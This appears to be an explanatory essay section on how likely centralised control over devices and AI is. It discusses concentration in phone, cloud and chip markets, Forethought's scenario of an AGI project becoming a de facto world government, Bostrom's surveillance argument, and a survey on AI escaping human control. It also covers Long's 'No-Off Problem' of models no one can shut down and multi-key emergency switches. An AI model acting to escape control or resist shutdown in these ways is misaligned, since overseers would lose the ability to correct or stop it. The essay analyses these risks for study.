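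The definition also fits some dictatorships badly. A human ruler who controls every machine has great influence over the future, so it isn't obvious that "humanity" has lost that influence, even though almost every human being has. An objective that outlives its author and resists correction fits the definition better. The difference might matter very little to the people living under either, because a regime that eventually falls can still kill millions first.

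Whether control can be restored depends partly on how the devices are designed. The Polish wind and solar farms, for example, could run without outside instructions. If a city's heaters could do the same, and residents could set them by hand, a hostile operator would lose much of its power as soon as people disconnected their heaters. That protection would disappear if the next model had no manual controls, or if the operator could lock the manual controls with an update.

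## Forecasts and market evidence: how likely is centralisation?

Competition and law help determine whether a manufacturer keeps manual controls on its heaters. They also influence how many kinds of device one actor can command, and in how many countries.

### Three outcomes, from most to least likely

Central control could be limited to one market or territory, where a single company or state would command many devices. This requires equipment that takes remote orders and people who can't easily refuse. Xcel and the officials in Zhengzhou each had this kind of power over one type of device or software. To command many types, a company would have to buy other manufacturers or make deals with them, while a state could compel them by law.

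Control could also extend across an alliance. In a world of a few rival blocs, each with its own suppliers of chips, AI and operating systems, a bloc's leading state could reach devices in several countries. This would work only if its allies accepted it or didn't notice. Some of the means already exist, since American companies supply the operating systems for most of Europe's phones, but no government directs all that software toward one objective.

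A single global objective requires much more, because one actor must absorb, defeat or bind every rival bloc and keep new ones from forming, as in Bostrom's singleton. That actor must also make the world's devices serve one utility function, which a singleton doesn't have to do.

An actor that commands most devices on Earth also commands many at home and in other countries, so global command can't be more likely than either of those smaller outcomes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some actor gains command of many kinds of device at home, a 40% chance that it then extends its command across an alliance, and a 10% chance that it then overcomes every rival. The chance of all three is 2%. These figures are invented, but separating the steps shows where people are likely to disagree. Someone who expects the leading bloc to have an overwhelming advantage in AI might put the last step at 60%,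 which raises the result to 12%.

### Economies of scale and control of updates

Much of the cost of running connected devices doesn't depend on how many there are. If a secure update service costs €10 million a year, a company with 100,000 devices pays €100 per device, and a company with 10 million pays €1. Small manufacturers therefore have a reason to rent the service from a large one, which can then reach their devices too.

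*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) argues that human institutions tend toward centralisation, perhaps because it helps with coordination, efficiency and growth. One example is the internet, where people once published without anyone's permission and a few companies now set the terms. But the tendency can reverse, as it did when the Roman Empire, another of the paper's examples, broke up.

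In 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published findings on phones and on cloud infrastructure, the computing power and storage that companies rent over the internet. The two markets are concentrated in different ways.

| Market | Concentration | What a supplier can do |
|---|---|---|
| Phone operating systems | Apple and Google together: 90–100% of UK mobile devices | Change the phone's software or block apps |
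| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon and Microsoft: 30–40% of UK spending each | Cut off a customer's computing |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML of the Netherlands: the only supplier | Refuse to sell or service the machines |

AI models don't fit easily into such a table, because companies often use several at once and free models have no sales to count. Balietti and colleagues say a few developers dominate the training of large models because the infrastructure costs billions of dollars. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the companies with the largest data centres has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023.

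Each of these suppliers has power over one part of the system. Apple can't update phones that run Google's software, and ASML can't update phones at all. The American government could have power over more of it, because Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are all subject to American law. If it ordered all four to serve one objective, they could challenge the order in court, and foreign customers would look for other suppliers. Those customers might leave slowly, since the British regulator found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year.

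### A lead in AI that keeps growing

A large lead in AI could help one country or company outgrow the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human researchers to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people.

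Suppose economies A and B follow the same path, with A one period ahead. If output grows by a constant percentage, A stays ahead by the same ratio forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider growth that keeps speeding up, so that output after $t$ periods is $e^{t^2}$. A's output divided by B's is then

$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}$$

A is 20 times as large as B when $t$ is 1 and about 150 times as large when $t$ is 2, although B is still only one period behind.

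The example assumes that B never learns from A. In practice, followers copy, buy or steal new technology, which shortens the lag. Growth may also meet obstacles that more AI can't quickly remove. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress where research depends on slow or expensive experiments, as in drug development. But they describe ways to make a temporary lead last, such as buying up scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others recognise their value.

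### Two routes to a world government

MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways explosive growth could lead to global government. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Alternatively, the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions so they can manage new technology and stop racing one another.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress note, examines how the first AGI project might take over without planning to. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. The project's governing board would probably have the final say over what its AI systems pursue. If those systems soon produced far more capable ones, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other armies and prevent anyone from catching up, which would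 make it the world's government in practice.

Forethought doesn't estimate how likely this is. The result depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its own government has an army and could take over the project. If a government ran the project, other states could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its AI. The Netherlands, for example, could stop exports of ASML's machines.

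Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to run the project, since the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. But outsiders would find a coalition harder to stop than a single country, because it would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain. A coalition could therefore make a world government more likely, even though it protects against a dictator.

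The coalition would also have to decide how to weight its members' votes. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could seize power by quickly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Forethought suggests fixed weights that favour larger countries, but admits that these could become very unfair as populations change. It recommends that the first arrangement expire after some years, so that members have to negotiate a new one.

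Forethought makes a less convincing case for leaving some countries out. It argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone on Earth multiplies it by only about ten. This may be a reasonable way to compare the variety of moral views, but for the billions of people left out, having no vote could matter just as much as it would under a single ruler.

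### Bostrom's case for central monitoring

Governments might also centralise control deliberately to prevent a catastrophe. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best argument for doing so. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

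An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, and governments could not have removed those materials from every home.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

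- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

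The threat of punishment doesn't stop people who are willing to die. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, the world contains about 8,000 such people. Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyse the recordings and pass suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. He calculates that watching everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year.

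False alarms could do more harm than the expense. Bostrom suggests that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would allow at most 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one in every 10,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly accused one person in 100, it would imprison 80 million innocent people.

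The system would also need to cover every country. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it valued their privacy, could become a haven for someone making a deadly virus. Bostrom concludes that some dangers would require strong global governance as well as surveillance. If a weapon gave an advantage to whichever state struck first, surveillance within each country would do little to prevent war, and it might even make war more likely.

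Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He adds that a world government captured by a harmful ideology, like a bad singleton, might never be corrected. He doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

Even if Bostrom is right about the threat, his argument supports much less than a global utility function. To prevent a few catastrophic acts, a central authority needs surveillance and the power to intervene, but it can otherwise leave people to pursue their own goals. Some threats also allow narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. However, a tag built to detect bomb-making could also detect plans for a protest. A few officials in Henan put a health system to a similar use.

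### Rival states and incompatible devices

States have good reason to keep a rival from controlling their devices. This concern led to the tests on Chinese-made buses in Norway and the American warning about hidden radios in solar equipment. A government that discovers a rival has remote access may switch suppliers or cut the connection, but it may also demand the same access for itself. Rivalry between states therefore makes a single global centre of control less likely, though it can strengthen national ones.

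Another obstacle is that manufacturers use different software and data formats, so a command that raises a thermostat's setting does nothing to a bus. A central controller would have to translate its objective into commands for thousands of products and keep those commands working after every update.

Competition authorities often try to remove barriers that stop different companies' products from working together, because customers can then switch more easily. In March 2025 the European Commission specified how Apple must open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices. Rules like this weaken Apple's hold over its customers, but they could also make it easier for one operator to run many brands of device through the same connection.

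Competition law has other limits. A regulator can block a merger, but a company can still grow by selling better products. And a parliament that wants central control can change the law.

### What open-weight models change

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its weights are the numbers inside the model, which are different from the weights of an objective. A household could use such a model to manage its heating without sending data to a company.

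On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI put the gap at 8 points on an index that combines many tests, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

Other measurements suggest that open models are further behind. In a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch AI's index, the gap there would be nearly eight months instead of four. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open models through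 outside companies that may run them less well.

A short lag makes it hard to keep a given level of AI exclusive for long. If a company refuses to serve a city, the city can use an open model that is nearly as good. But if growth kept speeding up, as in the example of the two economies, even a four-month lead could be decisive. Developers may also stop publishing their best models. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, expects this because training them costs hundreds of millions to billions of dollars and companies eventually need to earn the money back.

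The lag is much weaker evidence about who controls devices. A phone or connected thermostat typically accepts an update only if it carries a digital signature made with the manufacturer's secret key. An excellent open model might help a household write replacement software, but without that key the household can't install it on a locked device. Running a model also takes chips and electricity. Epoch AI found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, which gives the owners of data centres more power over everyone else.

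### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a direct channel for communicating about incidents. The American statement calls the technology "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese one calls it AI.

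On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their next talks, due in Shenzhen that month, to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new safety rules because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

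Neither government gave the other, or a joint institution, any authority over its AI companies or devices. An incident channel helps rivals avoid misunderstandings without ending their rivalry. The talks could eventually lead to joint inspections or limits, but so far they fit a world of competing blocs.

### What the published probabilities measure

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, has given one of the few explicit estimates. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup, in which AI helps powerful individuals seize political control, at 10% over the next 30 years. The estimate comes from the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, an interview published on 17 July 2025. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.35% a year.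 The published summary doesn't tie the figure to a particular country, and a coup somewhere in the world is much more likely than one in a given superpower.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers about the danger of losing control of AI, and forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users predict when somebody will announce the first general AI system. In February 2025, users expected this in mid-2030. By July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed October 2032.

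| Forecast | What it covers | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Davidson) | People seize political power with the help of AI | 30 years from July 2025 |
| 10% or more, according to just over half of the researchers surveyed | Humans fail to control advanced AI, which causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date in the question |
| October 2032 (Metaculus) | Somebody announces the first general AI system | The date is itself the forecast |

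None of these sources estimates the likelihood of the full global scenario, and a limited search found no forecast that does. The probability could be higher than Davidson's 10%, because the major powers could create a world government by treaty without any coup. It could also be lower, since someone who seized one country would still face rivals abroad. The researchers' answers concern AI that escapes human control, whereas the top-level actor in this scenario is usually a person, company or state. The two cases overlap only if an AI system sets the objective for the world's devices.

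Davidson's number is also one person's judgement. The frequency of past coups is a poor guide to the risk, because none of them relied on AI to replace soldiers and officials.

### The dangers of a centre and of having none

Some researchers propose governing AI through the chips that train it, because chips are easy to count and few companies can make them. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made this case in 2024 but also warned that poorly designed controls could threaten privacy, damage the economy and centralise power. An authority that can stop a dangerous training run might also stop a training run by a political opponent.

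Balietti and colleagues describe similar problems in all kinds of central institutions. When few people can see how decisions are made, corruption becomes easier. Leaders hear from fewer people and may persecute anyone who challenges them. They also have less reason to innovate, and everyone has to wait for the centre to work through its queue.

A system without a centre can be hard to stop when it causes harm. Long describes "protocol learning", in which many people contribute computers to train one model in return for part-ownership. Each computer holds only a piece of the model and nobody can extract the whole, so no participant could shut it down alone. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". If the model helped people build weapons, a court could order one participant to leave, but the others could keep running it.

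Long favours such systems and argues that their openness and shared control would reduce the overall risk. He also thinks they could become enormous. Bitcoin's miners used about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times the peak demand of the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. This shows that payments can bring together a vast network, but Bitcoin mining uses different calculations from AI training. In the largest practical demonstration Long describes, the trained model had a billion parameters, making it at least a hundred times smaller than what he calls frontier scale. No system had yet combined all the features his proposal needs.

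A network with no official centre may also develop an unofficial one. Balietti and colleagues study decentralised autonomous organisations, which replace managers with shared software and votes. Members usually have one vote for each token they own. A member with 10% of all tokens can therefore win every vote if the other members who take part hold less than 10% between them.

Several centres could limit one another. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose dividing authority over AI among many institutions, following the principles of federalism and separation of powers. They note that their design assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy. It offers little help against a dictatorship, or in a dispute between blocs that recognise no common court.

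Dividing power also means choosing who can stop the system. Suppose five institutions each hold a key to an emergency switch for a network of devices. Each institution has a 10% chance of falling under hostile control and a separate 10% chance of being unable to act in an emergency.

| Keys needed to stop the network | Chance that hostile holders can stop it | Chance that nobody can stop it in an emergency |
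|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys keeps both risks low only if the institutions fail independently. If all five answer to the same government, whoever captures that government gets every key.
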